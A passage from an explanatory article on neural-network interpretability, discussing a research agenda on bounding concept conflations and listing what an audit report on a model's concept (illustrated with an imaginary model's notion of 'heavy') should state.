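Greenspan and colleagues don't prove such a bound for any real network. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have yet to develop the toy model and general tool they propose. They expect rigorous results in toy models and hope to extend them to realistic ones. They acknowledge that the guarantees may weaken there and that a seemingly negligible detail may have a large effect.

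Success would still leave some conflations. A concept that combines weight and mass would probably be one of the main features, so the network could be wrong about the Moon even if the discarded details had no effect.

### What an audit report should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they studied, how uncertain the result is, which controls they ran and which explanations remain open. For a check on the consistency of a concept, the layer and the standard of sameness matter just as much. A truth probe can be reversed in one layer and correct a few layers later, and a network's concept of the number 3 can pass by the relations standard and fail by location. A report on an imaginary model's concept of heaviness could contain these entries:

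| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard of sameness | Two uses of "heavy" count as the same if exchanging their activations leaves the answer about the cart unchanged |
| Contexts sampled | 300 questions about moving loads on Earth, each from a different textbook |
| Layer | Layer 12 of 32, at the word "heavy" |
| Intervention | Replacing the whole activation with the one from the paired question |
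| Error rates | Caught 40 of 50 planted conflations; raised false alarms for 10 of 100 pairs with the same sense |
| Untested uses | Low gravity, languages other than English, and arguments with more than two steps |
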